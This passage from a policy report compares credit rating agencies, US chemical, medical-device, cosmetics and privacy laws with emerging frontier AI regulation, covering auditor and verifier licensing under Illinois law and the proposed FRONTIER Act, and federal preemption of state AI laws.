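Partnoy argued that these rules changed what the agencies sold. He imagined a private company that grades meat. Buyers pay for its grades because checking every piece themselves would cost more. If the company passes bad meat, buyers stop trusting it and it loses business.

Now suppose the government lets people buy only meat that an approved grader has marked Grade A. Sellers must pay for the grade whether or not anyone believes it. The few approved graders can charge more, and they can give a Grade A to meat bulked out with fat and filler as long as the government does not withdraw its approval. They are selling information and also permission, which Partnoy called a regulatory licence.

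He thought it explained why the agencies had prospered while their ratings became less informative. Orange County in California and several Asian governments and banks had suffered sudden downgrades or defaults in the 1990s, and the agencies often acted only after the bad news was public. He cited Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president at Moody's, who told regulators in 1995 that their use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the ratings business.

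Defenders of the rating agencies can point to the agencies' long-run record, some of which Partnoy himself cites. A 1958 study by W. Braddock Hickman found that 10% of the debt Moody's rated Aaa, its top grade, defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of the debt it rated Ba, just below investment grade. Many later studies also found that lower-rated debt defaulted more often.

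Hickman's figures do little to settle the argument, because they mostly cover years before regulators relied on ratings, when Partnoy would also expect ratings to be informative. The later studies are harder for Partnoy to dismiss. He replied that agencies keep their records accurate by correcting ratings after the fact, and that a downgrade can itself worsen a borrower's position. Both probably happen, but neither shows that the original ratings contained no information.

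### The mortgage ratings of 2007

The agencies' worst failure involved mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Banks repackaged some of these securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Sales of private mortgage-backed securities reportedly grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006. By early 2007, rating such complex products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

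The rating agencies kept approving mortgage-backed securities months after lenders to risky borrowers began closing. By late February 2007, 22 of these lenders had closed. Yet S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage-backed securities in the first week of July, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put another $7.35 billion under review, the Center for Public Integrity reports. The two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage-backed securities and CDOs to junk.

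The Senate investigators blamed the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. They also found that legal requirements to hold highly rated assets had pressured the agencies to inflate ratings. An SEC commissioner pointed out in the SEC statement that a bank or insurer may welcome an inflated rating because it can then hold a riskier, higher-yielding security with less capital.

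This fits Partnoy's argument well, but corporate bond ratings reportedly did not have the same problems. Companies paid for those ratings too, and the same laws relied on them, so neither the fee nor the regulatory licence can fully explain the failure. The mortgage products were also new and complicated. The agencies had not used data from periods of falling house prices, and some issuers worked out how the rating models operated and designed securities to pass them. A regulatory licence seems to do the most damage when the assessor doesn't yet understand what it is judging, because customers keep paying while it learns.

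### Thirteen years of removal

Partnoy had recommended removing ratings from the law in 1999. The SEC first proposed doing so on a large scale in July 2008.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | SEC proposes removing ratings from several rules |
| October 2009 | SEC removes them from six rules and two forms, but not from the net capital or money market fund rules |
| July 2010 | Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act orders every federal agency to remove them |
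| July 2011 | SEC removes them from rules and forms for selling securities to the public |
| December 2013 | SEC removes them from the net capital rule and some investment fund rules |
| June 2023 | SEC removes them from Regulation M |

In Section 939A, Congress chose no replacement for ratings itself but required each agency to find every rule that relied on them and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness the agency considered appropriate. By January 2014, several regulators besides the SEC had proposed or adopted changes, including the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Department of Labor, and the regulators of credit unions and housing finance (SEC, 2014).

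Removing credit ratings from Regulation M took longest. The rule stops firms that are selling a new security from buying it to push up the price. The SEC had exempted investment-grade bonds because their prices are hard to manipulate, and it needed a way to identify these bonds without ratings. Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* (2023) describes the successful change as the third attempt in 15 years. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, called it the "sixth and final" rulemaking under section 939A in a press release (SEC, 2023).

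The rating agencies do not seem to have caused most of this delay. GAO found that the SEC's own examiners had doubts about the 2008 proposals, worrying that money market funds would buy riskier securities without a minimum rating. GAO also questioned whether the SEC had staff with the skills to check each firm's credit judgements. When the SEC proposed the net capital change again in 2011, two of the five commenters on it objected to replacing ratings with a more subjective standard.

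The agencies did use their power against another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which ended their exemption from the liability that accountants and other experts face for misstatements in documents used to sell securities. In 2010 the three main agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities, including mortgage-backed ones. This threatened to shut down the market. The SEC then told issuers that it would not act against them for leaving the ratings out, which in effect restored the agencies' protection. That arrangement was still in force in 2024.

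This episode comes close to lock-in because Congress had chosen a rule it considered better, and the rating agencies blocked it by withholding a service the market could not do without.

### What replaced the ratings

Under the new net capital rule, a broker-dealer decides for itself whether a bond has only a "minimal amount of credit risk". It must follow written procedures, and it can consider factors such as default statistics and credit spreads (the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond rather than a safe one). A firm that prefers not to make this assessment can take the 15% haircut.

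One commenter pointed out that two firms could now apply haircuts of 9% and 15% to the same bond. Firms also benefit from judging the bonds they hold leniently, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a rating agency's. The SEC said it did not intend to let more bonds qualify, and suggested comparing firms' results with benchmarks that included credit ratings, so ratings remained useful for checking firms' judgements under the new rule.

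Under the threshold the SEC chose for Regulation M, a bond now qualifies if its issuer has at most a 0.055% chance of default over a set period, or about one in 1,800. Free Writings' *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Remove and Replace Credit Ratings References* (2023) explains that the lead manager of the sale calculates this using a structural credit risk model, which typically compares the value of a company's assets with its debts. The threshold is less precise than it looks because the result depends on the model, and the lead manager running that model wants the sale to succeed. Like a compute threshold, the number could also become outdated.

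The SEC avoided credit analysis when it decided which companies could use a shorter form to register new securities. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Short Form Criteria to Replace Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC's four tests look at factors such as how much a company has issued before and its history of regulatory filings. These are easy to check, but they are a better measure of how established a company is than of whether it will repay.

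Partnoy's own substitute for ratings was the credit spread. His *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* (2009) told the SEC that market measures had been much more timely and accurate than ratings. Issuers don't pay for credit spreads, and spreads change every day. But many respected observers shared the agencies' belief that house prices would keep rising, so spreads on mortgage products could also have looked reassuring before the crisis. In a panic, a rule based on spreads would require firms to find more capital just as everyone else was selling.

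The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, found the same difficulty elsewhere. FSB (2013) listed the main obstacles to removing ratings: suitable alternatives were hard to identify, small firms struggled to build their own systems for assessing risk, and international standards and private contracts still used ratings. In 2014 the FSB warned against replacing mechanical reliance on ratings with "mechanistic reliance on a very limited number of alternative measures", according to Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on ‘uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance*.

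### Where ratings stayed

The Basel standards, which national regulators use as a model for bank capital rules, still include ratings. Under their standardised approach, a loan to a company rated AAA generally counts at 20% of its value and a loan to an unrated company at 100%. A bank must hold capital of at least 8% of the resulting total, so a $100 million loan requires at least $1.6 million of capital if the company is rated AAA and $8 million if it is unrated. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required American regulators to write a version without ratings.

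The EU uses ratings in its bank rules. In 2013 it aimed to delete references to them from EU law by 2020, but only if regulators had found and introduced suitable alternatives. The European Commission examined the alternatives in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2016). Ratings were still in the capital rules when the 2020 date passed.

Congress ordered regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules before anyone had agreed on a substitute, whereas the EU made removal depend on finding one. The American approach led to removals, but regulators had to accept replacements with obvious defects. The EU avoided poor replacements by keeping a system whose weaknesses had been clear in 2008. A strict opponent of ratings would prefer the American outcome, while someone who thinks ratings are imperfect but informative could reasonably prefer the European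 one. On that second view, the survival of ratings in EU law is not lock-in, because nobody has shown that a better rule was available.

Ratings remained part of public policy even in the United States. In early 2020, when the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to companies during the pandemic, it required borrowers to have investment-grade ratings from "major" approved agencies. It needed a standard quickly, and ratings were the one already in common use.

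Section 939A also applied only to federal agencies' rules. Investment guidelines and loan agreements continued to refer to ratings, often naming particular agencies. GAO identified this as a barrier to new competitors, along with the years it takes to build a reputation. In 2024, ten agencies were approved, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch still earned 91% of the revenue. The economist Lawrence White (2009) had told Congress that more than 70 years of financial regulation had made these three firms central to the bond market. They kept that position after the rules were deleted, which is the clearest example of path dependence in this case.

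### Auditors and verifiers for frontier AI

Rating agencies are a precedent for the auditors that Illinois will require and the verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license. Independent audits are also under consideration in another federal proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, 2026).

Under the Illinois system, as with credit ratings, the company under review chooses and pays the assessor, and the law guarantees demand for the assessor's work. A developer that disliked one auditor's approach could look for a more accommodating auditor, much as issuers of mortgage products shopped for ratings. Illinois bars fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor would still want to be hired again the following year.

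But an Illinois auditor doesn't sell a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense. A developer must have an audit, but it can release a model without a favourable one. The law also has no closed list of approved auditors, so any qualified firm can compete. Levi and colleagues report that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor mainly reports whether a company followed its own plan, which is easier to check than a forecast of default.

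The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be much more like rating agencies, because they would hold a government license and judge the risk itself. If a developer needed a verifier's approval to comply with the law, the verifier would be selling the same kind of permission that Partnoy described.

In some ways, AI verifiers would start in a worse position than the rating agencies did. Investors who relied on inaccurate ratings lost their own money, so they had a reason to care about accuracy before any law required a rating. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm do not buy verification reports. Business customers and insurers could put some pressure on verifiers, but probably less than bondholders once put on Moody's.

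Accuracy would also be harder to measure for AI verifiers than for rating agencies. Researchers can compare thousands of credit ratings with later defaults, as Hickman did, but catastrophes are rare, so a verifier that approved every model might keep a perfect record for years. Verifiers would have very few clients, because few companies train frontier models, and losing a large client could threaten a verifier's business. Tests of frontier models resemble mortgage ratings more than corporate ones, because the methods are new and there is little past data.

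The FRONTIER Act does have one advantage over the old system, because it would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Before the crisis, Congress had barred the SEC from regulating the substance of the agencies' rating methods, and the Senate investigators counted this among the causes of failure. Illinois has given its officials far less power. DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them while they deploy a model and for five years afterwards.

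A regulator that could revoke licences would still need enough staff and time to do so. Congress gave the SEC 90 days to decide each rating agency's application and no express authority to examine the applicant first. GAO found that the SEC had registered 10 of the 11 applicants by July 2010, in some cases before resolving its staff's concerns. An office would face similar pressure if it had to license the first AI verifiers quickly so that developers could comply with the law.

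Revocation is also harder when there are few alternatives. If two organisations verified every frontier model, closing one could leave developers unable to comply, and officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that. Workplace safety testing is a more encouraging example. According to Partnoy, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test appliances, and OSHA later named it one of only two authorised testers for certain procedures. OSHA then opened the role to other laboratories and published criteria for approving them, and by July 1993 there were ten.

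Congress could also take the choice of verifier away from developers. After the crisis, it told the SEC to study randomly assigning rating agencies to mortgage products and similar securities. The SEC's staff concluded in 2012 that this could reduce the conflict of interest, but that issuers might pay other agencies for extra, more favourable ratings. The SEC did not pursue the idea. Random assignment might work better for frontier AI if the law recognised only the assigned verifier's judgement, though it would need several competent verifiers.

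A law requiring AI developers to buy approval from verifiers would be easiest to change in its first few years, before insurers and business customers began requiring that approval in their own contracts. After that, developers might still have to buy it even if Congress repealed the law.

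## How long weak first laws lasted in chemicals, devices and cosmetics

Some people fear that light AI laws will become permanent because legislators will never vote for anything stronger. The history of three US industries partly supports them. Congress took 40 years to strengthen its first general law on chemicals and 84 years to do the same for cosmetics, and it has kept the same main route to market for medical devices since 1976. California, by contrast, strengthened its privacy law after a little over two years.

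### Chemicals and the asbestos ban

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, EPA reviewed new chemicals before they went on sale, but companies could keep selling the about 62,000 chemicals already on the market without providing any safety data. To restrict one of these, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which TSCA did not define. EPA then had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would protect people adequately.

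According to Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), EPA made asbestos its test case because the dangers were so well known. It began work in 1979 and in 1989 issued a rule phasing out nearly all asbestos products. EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

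The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic. They objected mainly that EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. EPA had considered five versions of a ban, but they differed only in timing. TSCA listed restrictions in order, from a total ban down to milder measures such as warning labels. The judges held that EPA had to start with the mildest and work up, calculating the costs and benefits of each, until it found one that reduced the risk enough.

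The judges also objected to EPA's figures. EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, and had called lives saved later "unquantified benefits". For asbestos pipe, it had counted about three lives saved at a cost of $128–227 million, or $43–76 million per life. The judges would not let EPA use the uncounted lives to justify costs without limit. They also faulted EPA for refusing to assess the likely substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens.

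A few bans survived, mainly on products that companies no longer made. EPA had to ask the court which bans had survived, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1992). It never reissued the others, and it stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under that part of TSCA. According to GAO, EPA issued rules to control only five existing chemicals from 1976 to 2009.

Reformers mostly blamed the statute, but Rothschild, who studied EPA's internal records, puts more of the blame on officials. The White House budget office delayed the rule after lobbying from the asbestos industry, and pressed EPA to hand the problem to OSHA. When EPA estimated the rule's benefits, it left out some known diseases and risks to the general public, and it refused to put a monetary value on the lives it did count. Rothschild argues that EPA could have used information it already had to show that the benefits exceeded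 the costs.

If that is right, a better-prepared second rule might have survived in court. But EPA officials expected to lose, so they never tried one. Their pessimism had the same effect as the burden of proof, and one early defeat shaped how EPA used its powers for 25 years.

State legislatures acted before Congress, and by the 2010s they had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals. Manufacturers can't easily make a different product for each state, so many reformulated their products to meet the strictest law. The chemical industry then asked Congress for uniform national rules. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) also credits new European chemical programmes with helping to end the original law.

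When Congress amended TSCA in 2016, Democrats got two changes they had wanted since the asbestos ruling: EPA would ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, and the law would drop the words "least burdensome". In return, they accepted wider limits on state laws. EPA must still consider costs when it chooses a restriction, and must still show that an existing chemical is dangerous. *Chemical Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, had repeated the suggestion that companies should carry more of the burden of showing that their chemicals are safe.

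### The second asbestos ban

In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were known to import. Chemical trade groups said the rule went too far, while a union and several health groups said it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members in a way the court could remedy.

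This is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*), although it does not cover older asbestos still in place. Compliance had also begun to protect the rule. In May, the trade groups dropped one of their three claims because companies were already meeting the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

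The judges never decided whether the ban was justified, but a ruling from two months earlier suggests that it could have failed. On 15 September, the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. The rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges held that EPA had to find an unreasonable risk for each use, but it had made only one finding for the whole chemical. In 2020, however, EPA had judged the uses separately and found unreasonable health risks in 47 of them (Bergeson 2026).

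The judges also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, because EPA lacked evidence for it. In the 1980s, EPA had assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure to asbestos, which lowered the estimated benefits of the first ban. Congress rewrote the statute between the two cases, but EPA still lost partly because of how it had estimated exposure.

EPA had limited workers' exposure to methylene chloride to 2 parts per million over eight hours, while OSHA's older limit is 25. The judges questioned whether EPA had shown that the lower limit was necessary. A weak rule can therefore make a stricter one harder to justify later, even when different agencies wrote them.

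EPA has also changed its own plans and has proposed letting itself leave some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). The 2016 reform gave EPA stronger powers, but how much they protect people depends on who runs the agency and which judges review its work.

### Medical devices and chains of equivalence

In 1976, Congress sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. The manufacturer of a new high-risk device normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need review take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that is already legal to sell, called the predicate.

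At first, the predicate had to be a type of device sold before the 1976 law. Expert panels had sorted those older devices into classes, but nobody had checked whether each one was safe and effective. In 1990, Congress let manufacturers also use newer devices as predicates, including those cleared through 510(k). Device B could then enter the market because it resembled device A, and device C because it resembled B. C's manufacturer does not have to compare it with A, which FDA may never have assessed.

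Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each device is 3% worse than its predicate, too little for a reviewer to notice. After ten generations, the newest device is about 26% worse than the first. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how reviewers have come to clear heavily altered devices, and even novel ones, as equivalent to established products. In *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counted at least 85 AI-enabled medical devices that FDA had cleared using a predicate for a different part of the body.

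Faults can also pass from predicates to the devices cleared through them. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced newly cleared meshes back through several generations of predicates to find those descended from recalled products. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had undergone the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates it identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices cleared through such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to be recalled as devices cleared through matched predicates.

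The FDA could not have prevented most of this by checking recall records. Only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the next device was cleared, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. Another study, of more than 35,000 devices, found a smaller effect. Devices with three or more predicates under recall at the time were about 81% more likely to be recalled themselves, according to the University of Minnesota.

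FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to review the 510(k) route. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that 510(k) could not become a test of safety as long as it compared new devices with old ones. The Institute's committee recommended a new system and thought further investment in 510(k) would waste FDA's scarce resources.

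FDA replied that the 510(k) route should stay, and the agency still uses it. In 2011, about a third of devices entering the market came through 510(k), 67% needed no review beforehand and 1% went through full approval. So more than nine in ten of the devices FDA reviewed came through 510(k), and the 2023 recall study likewise reports that nearly all devices use it. In September 2023, FDA published draft guidance advising manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*. But guidance isn't binding, and in Fierce Biotech's view a real solution would need an act of Congress. Congress has had regular opportunities to pass one, since every five years it renews the fees that pay for device reviews.

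This may not be lock-in. The committee found no public-health crisis caused by unsafe devices, and it said that nobody yet had enough information to design the replacement. The 510(k) route may be partly responsible for that lack of information, because a manufacturer that only has to show equivalence to an older device has little reason to find out how safe the older device was. After 35 years, the committee still had too little data to say how much harm the route had caused.

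### Cosmetics

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let companies sell cosmetics without getting approval or reporting injuries. FDA could take a company to court over a contaminated or mislabelled product, but it had to prove its case. Congress required approval of most colour additives in 1960 and otherwise changed little. GAO warned in 1978 that FDA lacked the authority it needed to make cosmetics safer.

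FDA also lacked information. In 2016, it was investigating reports of hair loss linked to a cleansing conditioner called WEN. It had received 127 complaints when its inspectors learned that the companies selling the product had received more than 21,000, which they had no duty to pass on.

Congress finally passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act in December 2022, as part of a spending bill. Companies must now register their factories, list their products, keep evidence that each product is safe and report serious injuries within 15 working days. The FDA can order recalls, but it still doesn't approve products before sale.

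State laws helped to bring this about, as they had with chemicals. California passed a law in 2005 that made companies report ingredients linked to cancer or birth defects. In 2020, it passed a ban on 24 ingredients, starting in 2025, and Maryland passed a similar ban the following year. Large manufacturers wanted uniform national rules, and many already met stricter ones in Europe. The industry also got bad publicity in 2019 when, Rothschild recounts, government tests found asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's baby powder. The final federal law overrides differing state rules on matters such as registration and injury reports, but states may still ban ingredients.

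It took 84 years for cosmetics companies to face duties much like those that the first frontier AI laws place on developers, so the comparison makes the AI laws look a little weaker than they are.

### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act began as a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid to collect the signatures, and legislators offered to pass a similar law if he withdrew the measure. They passed the law in June 2018, within about a week. They preferred a statute because a measure passed by voters would have been much harder to amend.

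Business groups lobbied for amendments to narrow the law, and Mactaggart returned with a second measure, Proposition 24. Voters approved it by 56% to 44% in November 2020, four months after the attorney general began enforcing the original law. The measure set up a dedicated privacy agency, gave people more control over sensitive data, and ended companies' guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Some privacy advocates opposed it as too weak, and it exempted some smaller businesses. But it lets the legislature amend the law only in ways that further the measure's purpose, so the law is now easier to strengthen than to weaken.

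The ballot let supporters bypass a legislature in which industry had influence. Supporters of California's AI law could do the same, but New York has no such procedure for ordinary laws, and Illinois allows initiatives only on a narrow part of its constitution. Companies can use the ballot too. On the same day in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other firms won a measure exempting their drivers from a stricter employment law, after spending about $200 million on the campaign.

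### Four factors compared

| Law | Existing products exempt? | Who has to prove what | Can an agency tighten it alone? | Can states go further? | Time to a stronger law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1976 | Yes | EPA, that the risk is unreasonable | Yes, but courts demanded strong evidence | Mostly | 40 years |
| Medical devices, 1976 | Yes | Manufacturer, that the device matches an older one | In part | Rarely | None after 50 years |
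| Cosmetics, 1938 | Yes, and most new ones | FDA, that the product breaks the law | Very little | Yes | 84 years |
| California privacy, 2018 | No | State, that the company broke the law | In part | Yes | 2 years |
| US state AI laws, 2025–26 | Only from reports on new models | State, that the developer broke its duties or its own plan | Slightly, in New York | Yes, so far | – |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Until August 2027 | Provider, that its approach is adequate | In part | Mostly no | – |

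Exemptions for existing products should matter less for AI than they did for chemicals. Companies still sell many chemicals that were on the market in 1976, but developers replace a frontier model within months, so new models soon make up most of the market. Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

An AI law could still create chains of equivalence. The EU's code of practice lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a risk if it shows that, for that risk, its model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. This saves effort when little has changed. The exemption would begin to resemble 510(k) if the AI Office accepted reference models that had never had a full assessment.

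The burden of proof is the more worrying similarity. No American state requires a developer to show its model is safe. Even the release ban that New York dropped from its RAISE Act would have required the attorney general to prove in court that a model created an "unreasonable risk". EPA struggled with the same words for decades. In a lawsuit over a frontier model, the developer would also hold most of the evidence. An upgraded law that required the developer to show the risk was acceptable would be less likely to fail this way.

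Agency power alone seems to matter less. EPA banned no chemicals for 25 years, though it had the legal authority to do so the whole time. FDA had much less authority over cosmetics, and the result was similar.

States' freedom to pass stricter laws helped produce both federal reforms, but slowly. States could always regulate cosmetics more strictly than Congress did, yet California's law came in 2005, 67 years after the first federal law, and Congress took another 17 years to act. Companies wanted national rules once state laws began to differ in costly ways. The three state AI laws are still too similar to put much pressure on the industry to accept a stronger federal law. Illinois's audit requirement is the first difference likely to cost companies much.

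Four histories can't show how much each factor contributed. The privacy law differed from the others in several ways at once, and it had a wealthy sponsor.

### Why slow cases are easier to find

These examples also make weak laws look more durable than they usually are. People study TSCA and 510(k) because they lasted so long. The Air Quality Act of 1967 left the states to set air standards, and few people remember it because Congress replaced it with a much stronger law three years later.

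This bias could be large. Suppose legislatures pass two weak first laws every year and replace one after 4 years and the other after 40. Half of the weak laws passed are short-lived, but at any given time 4 short-lived laws and 40 long-lived ones are in force, so someone who surveyed the weak laws in force would find that 91% were long-lived. Anyone who used that survey to estimate *u*, the chance in the worked example that legislators tighten a light rule, would greatly underestimate it.

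A fairer test would track every first law on a new technology passed in, say, the 1970s, including weak laws that nobody strengthened because they worked well enough. For laws that proved inadequate, it would measure the delay from when people knew of a better rule. GAO was urging Congress to amend TSCA by 1994, so the delay by this measure was 22 years instead of 40, which is still far too long for people concerned about frontier AI.

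## Whether federal preemption would stop state rules from getting stronger

State laws helped push Congress to strengthen its rules on chemicals and cosmetics, and states have written the only American statutes on frontier models. Congress could end that role through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor because states may require employers to pay more, whereas the first federal cigarette warning was a ceiling because states could not require a stronger one on the pack. Under a floor, Congress or any state could adopt a stricter AI rule, but under a ceiling only Congress or a federal agency it has empowered could do so.

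Suppose, for illustration, that Congress has a 5% chance each year of strengthening a weak AI law, and the states together have a 25% chance. Under a federal floor, where either can act, the chance that someone strengthens the rules within five years is about 82%. Under a ceiling, where only Congress can, it is about 23%. In the worked example, starting with a light rule was worth 2.4*u*, where *u* is the chance of a later upgrade, so its value would be about 2.0 under a floor and 0.5 under a ceiling. Starting with a strict rule was worth 1.06, assuming legislators would relax it nine times in ten if it proved unnecessary. Starting light would therefore be the better choice only under a floor, which gives anyone who wants to begin with light rules and learn from experience a particular reason to oppose a ceiling.

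### Preemption without federal safety duties

The first proposals would have restricted the states without putting any safety duty on developers. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it.

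Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but they gave up the attempt in December 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes opposition from state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

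On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld a California law against selling pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

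Political pressure may stop state rules that a lawsuit would not. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a frontier AI bill. It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill might have failed anyway. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator, so supporting AI regulation doesn't seem to have ended his career. New York and Illinois, both run by Democrats, finished their frontier AI laws after the executive order. The pressure may therefore most affect legislators in the president's own party.

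### The Great American AI Act

By June 2026, some members of Congress were offering federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American AI Act* (2026). *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the draft appeared within weeks of the Illinois legislature passing its frontier AI bill.

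The draft would have barred states from having any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant everything a developer does before release, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough. States could still have regulated the release of a model and what happens afterwards, and their general laws would have applied to AI companies.

In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would have judged whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. No state requires a judgement of adequacy.

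The preemption, the duties on developers and the verification system would all have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but protections for whistleblowers would have stayed. Three years is a long time in this field. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold each year, they will use 64 to 125 times as much computation in three years.

One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

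### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier model provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. They narrowed the preemption to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk:

- what developers disclose about their models and how they manage risk
- audits and other assessments by outsiders
- reports of safety incidents to government

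They also removed the expiry date. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would last until Congress changed it, and so would the duties on developers.

In Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption and called the auditing provisions strong. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

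The sponsors weakened the bill in one respect. The June draft required every large developer to have a licensed verifier judge its framework. The FRONTIER Act would require this only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework, which is roughly what Illinois already requires.

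The bill would still be stronger than the state laws in several ways. Verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's benefits outweighed it. A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the maximum in New York and Illinois is $3 million for a repeated violation. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model, without warning if the danger was urgent. The first order could last 45 days, and anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

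The emergency section would also limit the federal government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised measures such as the June 2026 export controls, though officials could still use other powers for other reasons.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

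The preemption clause's wording leaves it unclear whether existing state laws are covered. The clause stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The Office of Rep. Trahan cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, but a duty that California created in 2025 would not obviously be "new" under a federal law passed later.

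A court could read "new" to mean anything beyond the federal duties, which would displace much of the three state laws. Or it could read the word to cover only duties that states create after the federal law, in which case the existing laws would survive, but California could not add Illinois's audit requirement to SB 53.

Under the first reading, there would also be a gap of up to a year when California could not enforce its requirement to publish a safety framework and the federal requirement would not yet apply. This is because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or hire a compliance auditor. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

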